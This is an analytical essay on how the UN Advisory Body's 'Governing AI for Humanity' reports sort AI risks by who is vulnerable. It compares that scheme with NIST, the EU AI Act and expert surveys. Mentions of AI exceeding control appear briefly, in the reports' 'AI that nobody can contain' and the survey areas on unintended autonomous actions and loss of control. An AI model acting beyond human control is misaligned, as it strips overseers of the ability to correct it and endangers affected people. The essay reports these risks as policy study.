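# How the UN report "Governing AI for Humanity" classifies AI risks by who is vulnerable

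## The Advisory Body and its list of who AI could harm

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, to recommend how the world should govern AI. The Advisory Body published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023 and a final report with the same title in September 2024. Both reports group the risks of AI by who or what it could harm, under headings such as individuals, society and the economy. The Advisory Body called this a vulnerability-based approach, in contrast to one that starts from the technology.

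The Secretary-General chose members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They worked in government, business, civil society and academia but served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a state. They completed the interim report in under two months and the final one in under three, with five months of consultation in between.

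The Secretary-General asked the Advisory Body first to analyse options for governing AI internationally. A second report could then give detailed recommendations on a new international agency. His terms of reference, reprinted in the final report, mention risk only once, as a field in which members should have expertise. He did not ask for a list of risks, so the classification is something of a by-product. Its standing is also modest. The report is non-binding, and in a note at the front the members described the text as "a majority consensus" and added that none of them need endorse every point. The classification is not among the report's seven formal recommendations, which mostly concern new institutions, such as a scientific panel, a global fund and a small AI office (summarised in the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases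 Proposals*, 2024).

### Three ways of looking at risk

In the interim report, the members said they had looked at AI risk from three perspectives. The first was harm from the technical limits of the systems themselves, such as bias and hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The second was inappropriate use, which included deliberate abuse, such as deepfakes and hostile information campaigns, and problems in ordinary work, where staff may trust a system too readily or lose skills they no longer practise. The third was vulnerability, or who could be harmed.

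For example, a program that screens job applications might mark down women. Someone looking at the technical side would see skewed training data, someone looking at the program's use would see an employer who never checked the results, and someone looking at vulnerability would see the rejected applicants, and perhaps women in the labour market generally.

The scheme did not cover every risk. The members gave a separate paragraph to what they called larger safety issues, including autonomous weapons, live biometric surveillance by police and AI that nobody can contain, and did not say which perspective these belonged to. They then chose to classify risks by vulnerability, mainly because they thought a complete and lasting list of AI risks was impossible, and made a first attempt in Box 3 of the interim report.

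Box 3 had thirty entries under six headings: individuals, groups, society, economy, (eco)systems, and values and norms. The brackets in "(eco)systems" allowed the heading to cover the financial system and critical infrastructure as well as the natural environment. Values and norms was the least detailed heading, listing ethical, moral, social and cultural values and legal norms without describing how AI might affect them.

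By the final report, the members were organising AI risks by who is vulnerable rather than by the technical and use perspectives. Bias and hallucinations still appear in the report, but only as examples.

### The four headings of Box 4

The revised list is Box 4 of the final report and has twenty-one entries under four headings. Box 3 of the final report covers the military and security uses of AI.

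The *Individuals* category covers harm to a person's dignity, body, prospects and rights. The entry on dignity and agency includes manipulation, surveillance and AI-assisted targeting. The one on physical and mental integrity lists loneliness alongside lethal autonomous weapons and medical diagnostics. "Life opportunities" means education, jobs and housing. The entry on rights is the most specific of the four, because the members paired each right with a practice that could threaten it. For example, they paired the presumption of innocence with predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it), and the right to a fair trial with programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

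*Politics and society* is the longest heading, with nine entries, and the most mixed. Two entries concern groups of people: unfair treatment of groups, for instance by gender, and the differential impact of AI on children, older persons, persons with disabilities and other vulnerable groups. The rest concern shared institutions and conditions. The members listed elections under democracy, deepfakes under information integrity, and both terrorism and the policing of migrants and refugees at borders under international and national security.

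The seven entries under *economy* are terse, and power concentration and technological dependency have no examples. The members included "underuse of AI" because people can miss out on its benefits. Their interim report gave the example of schooling, where hundreds of millions of students lack good teaching resources and excessive caution about AI might keep it that way. The opposite entry is overuse, or "technosolutionism", the habit of using technology to fix problems that are not technical. Unemployment is not listed under *economy*. Jobs appear only among the life opportunities of individuals, so a reader has to treat a slump in the whole labour market as many separate personal losses.

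*Environment* has a single entry, on excessive consumption of energy, water and materials, including rare minerals.

The headings overlap a good deal. Nudging, or steering people's choices by how options are presented, appears three times under individuals alone. Autonomous weapons appear under individuals and again under politics and society. Classifying risks by who is vulnerable leads to this overlap because one technology can hurt several parties, so the entries are not all separate risks.

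### What changed between the versions

| Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Individuals (5 entries) | Individuals (4): life, safety and security joins physical and mental integrity; housing replaces financial stability among life opportunities |
| Groups (5) | Politics and society (2): unfair treatment of groups; impact on children, older persons and others |
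| Society (7) | Politics and society (6): two entries on security become one |
| Values and norms (5) | Politics and society (1) |
| Economy (5) | Economy (5): unequal opportunity and resource distribution become one entry; underuse and overuse become two |
| (Eco)systems (3) | Economy (1): financial systems, critical infrastructure and institutions; Environment (1): consumption of resources |
| No entry | Economy (1): intellectual property protection |

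Much of this only tidies the list. Nothing was lost by merging four kinds of value and one kind of norm into a single line. Removing the heading for groups is more serious, because the list is meant to show who is at risk and that heading came closest to naming them. The functioning of communities and social equality no longer have separate entries, and children now share a heading with elections and deepfakes. The members were still interested in groups, though, since they gave children a separate box directly after Box 4.

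Breaking up the "(eco)systems" heading also had drawbacks. The heading had grouped together things that everybody depends on at once. Under economy, a power grid looks like an economic asset, although a blackout also endangers hospital patients. The environment became a separate and narrower category. The interim report listed strain on "environment/climate/natural resources", whereas the final report covers only the resources AI uses up. The list no longer mentions climate, and carbon emissions and discarded hardware don't obviously fit anywhere in it. The members gave no reason for this alongside Box 4.

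The list now has an entry for intellectual property. In the text of the interim report, the Advisory Body had already expressed concern about creative work if the law failed to protect it, but had not given the point an entry. Loneliness is a newer concern. The closest item in the earlier version was "fake friends", an example under cultural diversity and human relationships, where it remains. Other additions are access to health care, organised crime, and freedom of assembly and movement, which the members linked to tracking technology in public spaces. Some of these additions probably came out of the "deep dives", the consultations by topic that the Advisory Body held in spring 2024. One of the earliest, on 2 April, covered intellectual property, and another, on 22 May, covered health. The Advisory Body also held a session on the environment on 20 May, so it is harder to explain why the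 environment has only one entry.

The phrase "individuals, groups, societies/economies/(eco)systems" comes from the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a survey of experts for the Advisory Body. It appeared in a question about whom or what respondents particularly feared AI would harm in the next 18 months. The final report prints the phrase on the page after Box 4, so it is easy to mistake for the box's headings. The survey ran in May 2024, between the interim and final reports, and the phrase matches five of the six headings in the interim version, so the organisers presumably took it from there.

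### The promised framework and taxonomy

The members meant Box 3 of the interim report as a first step, which they would develop into "a risk assessment framework, building on existing efforts". Such a framework would normally explain how to judge the likelihood and severity of each harm, and who should judge them. Box 4 of the final report explains neither and does not rank its entries by priority. The members do call their approach in the final report "an open-ended framework" and a possible foundation for managing risk, but they had already supplied a foundation nine months earlier. The Advisory Body's twelve-month term ended in October 2024, a few weeks after the final report was published.

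The members suggested a related task for the proposed AI office. Box 15 of the final report lists things the office might deliver in its first year, including "a global governance risk taxonomy", a review of AI policies and a map of the organisations involved. All three were meant to guide and monitor the office's own work. The formal recommendation for the office does not include the taxonomy.

No published version of either the framework or the taxonomy had been found by December 2026. The closest equivalent to the AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Global Partners Digital (2024), a digital policy organisation, read the proposal as building on the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. That office became ODET on 1 January 2025, and UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives it the task of supporting governments'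 decisions on AI under the Global Digital Compact, agreed in September 2024. The AI material on UN ODET's *Publications* page includes a report on how to finance AI capacity-building, with five supporting documents. An unpublished taxonomy may exist, since the Advisory Body imagined it as a guide for the office itself.

Better evidence comes from Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had been the Advisory Body's research lead. Fournier-Tombs wrote The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) just after the General Assembly had established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a body of 40 experts that originated in the Advisory Body's first recommendation. Fournier-Tombs thought that the Scientific Panel would "clearly need a systematic approach to evaluating risk", which suggests that it did not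 already have one to use. The article cites three earlier attempts at classifying AI risks: an MIT database of some 1,600 risks, the severity levels in the EU's AI Act, and a US National Institute of Standards and Technology scheme that distinguishes harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. It does not mention Box 4, although the US scheme closely resembles it.

The article also shows how much the Advisory Body had left open. Fournier-Tombs asked who should collect the data, who should analyse them, and whether the assessment should be global or country by country, and found four different answers in existing UN practice. Fournier-Tombs suggested starting with a global assessment modelled on the UN's climate panel and adding national ones later, all in a form that allows comparison from year to year. Box 4 has no measures to compare, so it would need a good deal of work before anyone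 could use it this way.

The Scientific Panel has so far organized its work by subject rather than by who is at risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a first, preliminary report in July 2026, and the official page for the *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains. One is economic implications, and another is human rights, information and democracy. The older concern with who is vulnerable appears in the panel's finding that many harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged. The panel also said that it was not trying to cover every risk. It plans to produce briefs on particular themes and to consider what governments conclude in their Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its next steps do not include a framework or taxonomy.

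The Scientific Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and could still supply one. But it could not cover all of Box 4, because the General Assembly confined the Panel to non-military matters, which excludes lethal autonomous weapons and the like.

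## The argument for sorting risks by who is harmed

Nobody has yet built the framework that the Advisory Body promised. Whether the idea behind it was sound depends largely on the meaning of "vulnerability", which the members did not define in the risk chapter of either report.

### What vulnerability means

Disaster researchers usually split risk into three parts. A hazard is something that can do damage, such as a flood. Exposure means people or property are in its way. Vulnerability means the conditions that make them likely to suffer if it reaches them, such as weak walls, poverty or the lack of a warning system. Two families on the same flood plain are equally exposed, but the one with insurance and a car is less vulnerable.

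In ethics, "vulnerable" in the wide sense describes everyone, because everyone has a body and depends on other people. In the narrow sense, it describes people who are less able than others to avoid harm or recover from it, which gives them a claim to extra protection. Rules on medical research, for example, usually include special safeguards for children and prisoners. Some ethicists dislike labelling whole groups as vulnerable, since a rich pensioner and a poor one may have little in common. They prefer to ask what in a person's situation puts them at risk.

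The hazard in the hiring program that marks down women is its skewed ranking. Women who apply to a company that uses the program are equally exposed to this hazard, but some are much more vulnerable than others. An applicant who already has a good job loses little. One who is out of work, has no savings and lives far from other employers could lose a great deal, and she can't complain if she never learns that a program ranked her.

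The UN AI Advisory Body was loose about who counts as vulnerable. In one paragraph of the final report, it wanted to look at risks from the perspective of "vulnerable communities and the commons", which suggests particular groups and shared resources. A few paragraphs later, it wrote of "those who could be harmed by AI", which could be anyone. Box 4 mostly uses the broader meaning. Its headings list who is exposed, and most of the examples under them are hazards, such as deepfakes or predictive policing. "Exposure-based" might have been a better name for the classification, since only a few entries, like the one on children, older persons and persons with disabilities, have much to do with why some people would suffer more than others.

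### The argument and its premises

The members gave their reasons in a few short paragraphs. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI and its uses change so quickly that no list of AI risks can stay complete.
2. The same risk affects different people and societies differently.
3. If policymakers ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable, they get an agenda for action, which a list of dangers does not give them.
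4. Therefore, it is more useful to classify AI risks by who is vulnerable.

To support its conclusion, "Governing AI for Humanity" had to show that asking who is harmed is more helpful than asking about the technology or its use, not just that it is helpful.

Few people would dispute that lists of AI risks go out of date. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also declined to recommend an exhaustive taxonomy in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which is meant to help companies and governments decide which risks are too severe to accept. Every classification has this problem, including Box 4, which gained loneliness and intellectual property in nine months. Box 4's headings should outlast its entries, since there will still be individuals, societies and economies in twenty years, but "malicious use" and "malfunction" are just as general and should last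 just as long. The premise is therefore a reason to prefer broad headings to detailed lists, but not to prefer headings about victims in particular.

There is good evidence that the same risk harms some groups more than others, a difference that overall figures can obscure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described research from the US and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment. Several other studies, however, found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or risen.

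Exposure to AI also differs between countries. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging ones. But the Advisory Body pointed out, in a box on economic opportunities, that rich countries are also better prepared to adapt. Disaster researchers draw the same distinction between exposure and vulnerability, which the Advisory Body unfortunately did not carry over into Box 4.

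Still, one can accept that harm is uneven and sort risks by cause. Bengio and colleagues sorted them this way, then reported who suffers most from each. The case for sorting them by who is harmed therefore rests mainly on the claim that doing so gives policymakers an agenda.

### Children as the demonstration

The members used children as an example of how this would work. Box 5 of the final report lists measures raised in their consultations, including mandatory assessments of how AI systems affect children, a rule against using children as subjects of AI experiments, research into children's social, cognitive and emotional development, and products that children help to design. The members also wanted children to have a right to disengage from technology.

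The example of children is the best support in either report for sorting risks by who is harmed. Someone who started from the technology would probably have thought of privacy and content filters, but might not have thought of a right to disengage or the long-term effects on how children see themselves, because those require thinking about growing up with AI.

However, children are an unusually easy case. The law already defines who is a child, nearly every state has ratified a treaty on children's rights, and hardly anyone denies that adults should protect them. The women in the hiring example are a harder case, because somebody first has to notice that they are losing out. After that, one could write a similar box for them, in which employers have to compare how the program ranks men and women, tell applicants about it, and let women's organisations test it.

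The program might instead mark down people with gaps in their employment history, who could be carers, former prisoners or people recovering from an illness. They don't think of themselves as a group, and no organisation represents them. A policymaker working from a list of vulnerable groups would probably miss them, but an auditor examining the program could find them. The members partly anticipated this. They accepted that the groups of concern can vary, and they argued for inclusive representation so that policy would not overlook whole sections of humanity. But representation is less helpful to people who don't know they have a grievance, such as applicants who have no idea why they never get an interview.

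Identifying the victims also doesn't settle what to do for them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, discusses mathematical findings that a system may be unable to meet every standard of fairness at once. An employer could have the program shortlist men and women at the same rate, or could make sure it wrongly rejects good male and female candidates at the same rate. It may be impossible to do both, and the employer can't decide between them just from knowing that women are at risk.

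### Objections to Box 4

The classification has no measure of likelihood or severity, which is a serious gap. Suppose the hiring program causes 5 in every 100 female applicants to lose an interview. If one company with 1,000 female applicants uses it, 50 women lose an interview, and if 200 such companies use it, 10,000 do. Box 4 has the same entries for both cases, although a regulator might ignore the first and ban the second. Raman and colleagues count large-scale discrimination among the risks that may be intolerable, and they recommend weighing each outcome's likelihood against its severity.

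In their defence, the Advisory Body's members described their approach as open-ended and never presented the box as a finished tool. It also makes sense to find out first who is affected, since the severity of a harm depends partly on who suffers it. The *AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, also gives examples of harms without ranking them. But it defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude and gives guidance on measuring and managing risks, all of which the Advisory Body left for later.

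Another objection is that some entries in Box 4 don't identify who is harmed. Overuse of AI is a cause of harm, and technological dependency is a condition of a country or company. The best reply comes from disaster research, which treats vulnerability as a condition. A country that depends on foreign software is more likely to suffer if the supplier withdraws it, just as a house with weak walls is more likely to collapse. On this reading, technological dependency belongs in a list of vulnerabilities more clearly than deepfakes do. But this reply doesn't justify including overuse, and it means that the members mixed at least two principles of classification in one box.

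Accountability is a bigger problem, because the members made it part of their case. They wrote that their approach could shift attention to who is at risk and where, and to "who should be accountable in each case". Box 4 lists who is at risk but not where, and it doesn't match any harm with a person or organisation that should answer for it.

Several parties could be responsible for the hiring program, including the company that built it, the employer that bought it and whoever supplied the data. Which one is responsible depends on the contract, the law and what each party knew, so the members arguably could not sensibly have picked one in advance. They were aware of the difficulty, and warned elsewhere in the final report that fewer and fewer people may answer for harms that result from their decisions to automate. But they could at least have named the usual candidates and the duties of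 each, as European lawmakers did.

### The hiring program in four classifications

The EU AI Act, the International AI Safety Report and the NIST framework are useful comparisons because they cover much the same material but arrange it differently.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Where the hiring program goes |
|---|---|---|
| Box 4 of the Advisory Body's final report (2024) | Who or what AI could harm | Individuals; politics and society; economy |
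| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | How the harm comes about | No obvious place |
| EU AI Act (2024) | What people use the system for | High-risk uses |
| NIST (2023) | Who or what suffers the harm | People; organisations |

In Box 4, the program belongs under *individuals* because jobs are among a person's life opportunities, under *politics and society* as unfair treatment on grounds of gender, and under *economy* as unequal economic opportunity. If the employer trusts the program blindly, overuse of AI applies too. An official who counted entries could therefore count one program three or four times, but the overlap is useful because it distinguishes harms that may need different remedies. A single rejection is a personal loss that a court could put right, while a pattern of rejections keeps women out of a profession. The Scientific Panel's subject domains overlap in the same way, since the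 program concerns both economic implications and human rights. Box 4 doesn't show why the program ranks women lower or who sold it.

The International AI Safety Report is much better on causes. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society. The 2025 edition put bias under malfunctions, and its table of the sources of bias included a hiring dataset that favours certain groups because employers did so in the past. An engineer would find this more useful than Box 4 because it identifies the stage of development where the fault arose. It is less useful to the job applicant, who appears only as part of a demographic pattern in the data.

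The 2026 edition has no section on bias. Bengio and colleagues limited their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, saying they wanted to complement broader assessments, including the Scientific Panel's. The nearest sections cover reliability and the labour market, and neither is really about discrimination. The report also covers only general-purpose AI, so a program that only ranks applicants would fall outside it unless it was built on a large language model. This division of labour was reasonable, but it shows how a common and well-documented harm can be left out of a classification that focuses on the most advanced systems.

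The EU AI Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and attaches strict duties to a list of high-risk uses. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure rules, and most of the rest carry few duties or none. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the high-risk list. Its provider must manage risks and examine the training data for bias, and the employer must arrange human oversight and inform applicants. The Act therefore specifies who is responsible, which Box 4 does not. But because the tier depends on use, not outcome, a hiring program that harms women is in the same tier as one that harms nobody.

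When the European Commission considers adding a use to the Act's high-risk list, it must also take into account whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position relative to whoever deploys the system, for example because of their economic circumstances. This idea of vulnerability is narrower and more practical than the Advisory Body's. The requirement suggests that policymakers can sort risks by use and still pay attention to victims.

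NIST's list is the closest to the UN's. It divides harm to people into individual, group and societal harm, which match the first three headings of the Advisory Body's interim list. Its category for ecosystems covers the financial system as well as natural resources, as does "(eco)systems" in the interim list. NIST published its framework eleven months before the interim report, so classifying risks by victim was not new. The Advisory Body moved further from NIST's list in the final report, when it dropped the heading for groups and split up "(eco)systems".

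The clearest difference is that NIST counted organisations among the victims. Under its scheme, the employer with the biased program is also harmed, through damage to its reputation or the cost of a lawsuit. This gives managers a reason to act, and NIST wrote the framework mainly for organisations that design, deploy and use AI. The scheme also lists a company's damaged reputation alongside an applicant's lost career. The Advisory Body wrote for governments and included risks that a company would be unlikely to list, such as power concentration.

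The two lists may diverge further. Box 4 explicitly lists misinformation, while NIST is revising the framework after the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Published criticism on responsibility and power

Most of the published criticism concerns the interim report. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024), a law professor, welcomed the interim report's attention to existing harms such as discrimination and surveillance, but warned that identifying harms was not enough. Kaye wanted the advisory body's members to say which rules of international law applied to specific harms and explain which institutions could enforce those rules. Kaye was also surprised that the members had never mentioned the UN's own human rights office.

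In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response to the UN's consultation, Bryson and Barbora Bromová objected that the members sometimes wrote as though AI itself did things, which made it easier to forget the people who develop, deploy and use it. They thought some of the risk categories were abstract and redundant, but called the list of harms to individuals excellent.

They also disagreed with the members about the law. In the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report (2023), the members had written that the opacity of AI systems made it hard to tell where responsibility should lie. Bryson and Bromová replied that the seller is responsible unless it can prove that somebody used the product inappropriately, and that deployers are liable to their customers regardless. This is a useful correction, but it fits the hiring example badly, because the rejected applicant is not a customer of the software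 company or the employer. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noticed a similar gap and asked for a separate category for people on the receiving end of AI. The victim-based approach has an advantage here because it starts with the person harmed, even if that person has no contract with the seller or deployer.

*Responsible AI Governance*, a response by 25 academics including Stahl and Townsend, proposed using international human rights law both to assess harm and to assign responsibility, with binding rules in place of self-regulation. For the hiring program, a right to equal treatment at work would identify the person wronged and oblige the state to act.

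The members accepted some of this. In the final report, they put human rights at the centre of AI governance, called for accountability across jurisdictions and mentioned the human rights office. They also reported that many people they consulted wanted remedies for harm, and that some wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". But they concluded from the consultations that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to do the monitoring and enforcing. This may have been realistic, but it did little to settle who should answer for each harm.

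The final report has drawn less criticism. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, worked from a leaked draft and complained that the members had not shown which risk-management tasks other bodies were failing to perform. After publication, Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer, wrote in Asia Times that the report lacked detail about particular applications. Assaad also objected to the statement that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control it, arguing that this is untrue of many systems and that talk of AI evolving by itself shifts responsibility away from its designers.

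Assaad is right that a simple ranking program can be understood, and an employer should not be able to claim ignorance of how it works. But the members did not offer opacity as an excuse, since in the next sentence of the final report they complained that decision makers do not have to answer for using systems they don't understand.

Critics have been harder on the UN's treatment of concentrated power. Kaye noted that the interim report began with the dominance of a few companies and states, yet did not discuss competition policy. He also asked why, if concentration was the problem, the members wanted countries to make their rules more compatible, which mainly suits multinational companies. The final report again identifies concentration as a problem and records calls for fair competition, but none of its seven recommendations is about competition policy.

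McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, sees the same pattern across several years of UN documents, including the interim report. McNeil mainly criticizes the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, especially its support for a global AI fund. If the fund relies on the dominant companies for computing power and expertise, poorer countries could gain access to AI while becoming more dependent on those companies. The Advisory Body had also recommended a global fund, so the criticism probably applies to its final report too. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot redistribute control over AI by passing resolutions, but thinks it could at least admit the contradiction.

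A classification by victims makes problems like power concentration easy to overlook, because the powerful appear in it only indirectly. Box 4 lists power concentration in one line under *economy*, without saying who holds the power or who suffers from it. Yet concentrated power can make everyone else more vulnerable in the disaster researchers' sense. For example, if nearly every employer buys its hiring program from the same company, a woman whom the program ranks unfairly would struggle to find an employer that uses a different one.

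## What surveyed experts said about who is at risk

The Advisory Body also collected its own evidence through a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 people in 68 countries. The results are in an annex to the final report.

Respondents rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They gave one rating for AI as a whole and one for each of 14 areas of harm. They could also write comments, including about who they expected AI to hurt.

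### Who answered

The organisers invited their own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including people who had taken part in the deep dives. During the two weeks they kept adding experts recommended by early respondents and regional networks, mainly experts from regions underrepresented in discussions of AI. They did not publish the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. That August, they invited over 1,000 people to a companion survey on the benefits of AI, and 121 responded.

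The Pulse Check's respondents were less balanced than the final report suggests when it calls them a "strong, balanced global sample". Half of them (175) were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group (the Western group), which in the survey includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. The United States accounted for 72 respondents (21%), and China and Canada for 14 each. By residence, the Western share rises to 57%, because some respondents from other regions lived in Western-group countries. Only 30 respondents came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe.

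Some imbalance in the sample was unavoidable because there is no register of the world's AI experts from which to draw names at random. But the 348 respondents were found through contacts and referrals, so their answers can't show what share of all AI experts agree with them. The sample probably leans towards people who already cared about governing AI, since some had been advising the UN on it that spring.

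Comparisons within the sample are safer. For instance, the proportion of women was almost identical among Western and other respondents, so gender balance does not explain a gap between the two groups. Small differences still mean little, because individual answers typically fell about a point from the average. With that much variation, the averages of two random halves of a sample this size could easily differ by 0.2 by chance.

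The question was about whether harm would grow, so someone who thought biased hiring programs were already doing as much damage as they ever would could honestly have answered "not concerned". "Concern" also combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, the two measures missing from Box 4. The 18 months ended in November 2025, but the answers can't be marked right or wrong because a level of concern isn't a forecast.

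### What worried them

Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. Half said they had become more worried in the previous three months, and hardly anyone had become less worried. Most also expected AI's technical change (74%) and adoption (89%) to accelerate.

The table shows the share of surveyed experts who were concerned or very concerned about each area, followed by average scores out of 5. The letters come from the survey's charts because the final report's main text gives the wrong letters for inequality and discrimination.

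| Area | Concerned or very concerned | Men | Women | Western group | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j. Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.02 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| b. State use in armed conflict | 75% | 4.05 | 4.20 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| h. Inequality from control of AI | 74% | 3.95 | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| a. Malicious use by non-State actors | 72% | 4.01 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| l. Discrimination | 67% | 3.61 | 4.21 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
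| c. State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.70 | 3.98 | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| m. Human rights violations | 61% | 3.49 | 4.12 | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| d. Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.48 | 3.92 | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| k. Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.50 | 3.97 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| n. Environmental harms | 55% | 3.29 | 3.83 | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| i. Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.43 | 3.72 | 3.49 | 3.62 |
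| g. Harms to labour | 52% | 3.37 | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| e. Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 42% | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| f. Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 2.88 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Only the two lowest-ranked areas worried fewer than half of respondents, and they are also the closest to the loss-of-control risks discussed in the next section.

Concern differed most by gender. Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, and the gap was widest on human rights violations (4.12 against 3.49). Women ranked discrimination third, while men ranked it sixth. Technical background doesn't explain the gender gap. A larger share of men had trained or developed AI (43%, against 28% of women), but women were more concerned overall both among people with that experience (4.07 against 3.89) and among those without it (4.17 against 3.82).

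Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas. Most of the gaps were too small to mean much, but they were around 0.3 for inaccurate information in critical fields, unintended autonomous actions and harmful corporate use. This is a guess, but a wrong diagnosis from a medical AI may be more frightening in places with no second doctor to ask.

Non-Western respondents also differed by region. On discrimination, African respondents averaged 4.24, while those from Asia and the Pacific averaged 3.74, slightly below the Western figure. On State use of AI in armed conflict, the two groups averaged 4.45 and 3.93. Latin American and Caribbean respondents were unusually worried about jobs (3.96, against 3.36 in the Western group), but there were only 30 of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

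Technical experience made little difference to how concerned respondents were. The 127 people who reported it averaged 3.95 for overall concern, and the other 221 averaged 4.00. The widest gap in any area was 0.3 of a point, on the environment, where the technical group worried less. The two groups gave the same average score for unintended interactions among AI systems.

The gender results support the members' case for inclusive representation well, but the regional results support it less clearly because the largest regional differences depend on small groups of respondents.

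### A survey only partly built on the classification

According to a footnote in the final report, the organisers based the 14 areas on the vulnerability-based classification. This is true of areas g to n, which mostly identify something that AI could harm, such as jobs, information or the environment. Area k is a doubtful case, since a misdiagnosis is a failure of the system and harms the patient. Areas a to f are sorted by who or what causes the harm: criminals and terrorists, states, companies, or AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. They are closer to the interim report's "inappropriate use" perspective.

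Mixing the two principles makes the ranking hard to interpret. A respondent who fears that an enemy state will release a fake video of a president surrendering could express this under b, j or both. Someone who fears disinformation from any source can express all of that worry under j, whereas a general fear of hostile people using AI is split between a, b and c. So the fact that information integrity ranked first doesn't show that experts thought it mattered more than war.

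In the areas sorted by cause, between 61% and 75% of respondents were concerned about each of the four deliberate uses of AI, but only 42% and 38% about the two kinds of unintended behaviour. Whether harm was intended evidently affected their concern, but Box 4 does not record intent because it classifies risks by who is vulnerable.

The question closest to the Advisory Body's approach was an open-ended one about whom or what AI might harm. Staff in the envoy's office tagged the 188 usable answers with keywords and presented the keywords as a word cloud. Forty-six answers named the global South and 43 named marginalized communities. Children, women, young people, creatives and workers whose jobs could be automated were also prominent. A few respondents mentioned coders, teachers or people who treat AI as a companion.

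The global South came up in about a quarter of the usable answers but only 13% of the whole sample. These figures depend on the tagging, because "Africans", "sub-Saharan Africans" and "low-income" had their own keywords but might reasonably have counted towards the global South. The organisers did not separate the answers by region, so one can't tell how many of the people who mentioned the global South live there.

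Even so, the word cloud is more specific than Box 4 about who is vulnerable. The members asked "where" people are at risk, and many respondents named a place, while others named occupations. The global South has no entry in Box 4, although the members had these answers months before they published the final report. The closest entries are technological dependency and unequal economic opportunities.

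The published results don't connect the harms respondents rated with the groups they named in the open question. For example, they don't show whether someone who wrote "women" also rated discrimination at 5, or whether the people who named the global South were thinking of lost jobs, foreign control of technology or war.

### The Delphi study of 2026

A later study did make that connection, at least for broad categories of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 risks from the MIT database that Fournier-Tombs cited. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland wrote it with many of the experts they surveyed.

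The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and optional reasons. In October, they saw the distribution of ratings, read the reasons and could change their own ratings. They repeated this step in November. The aim is to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding and leave the real ones. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

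To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no extra measures. With practical and cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

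These figures are less alarming than they sound. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, but also if it caused a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried, and just 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm. The researchers warned that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

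The vulnerability ratings are more useful here. The researchers defined vulnerability as exposure (how much someone deals with or depends on AI) plus sensitivity (how badly the harm would hurt them). Disaster researchers would treat exposure and sensitivity separately, but the definition is clearer than anything in the Advisory Body's risk chapter. Responsibility combined the obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal part in the harm.

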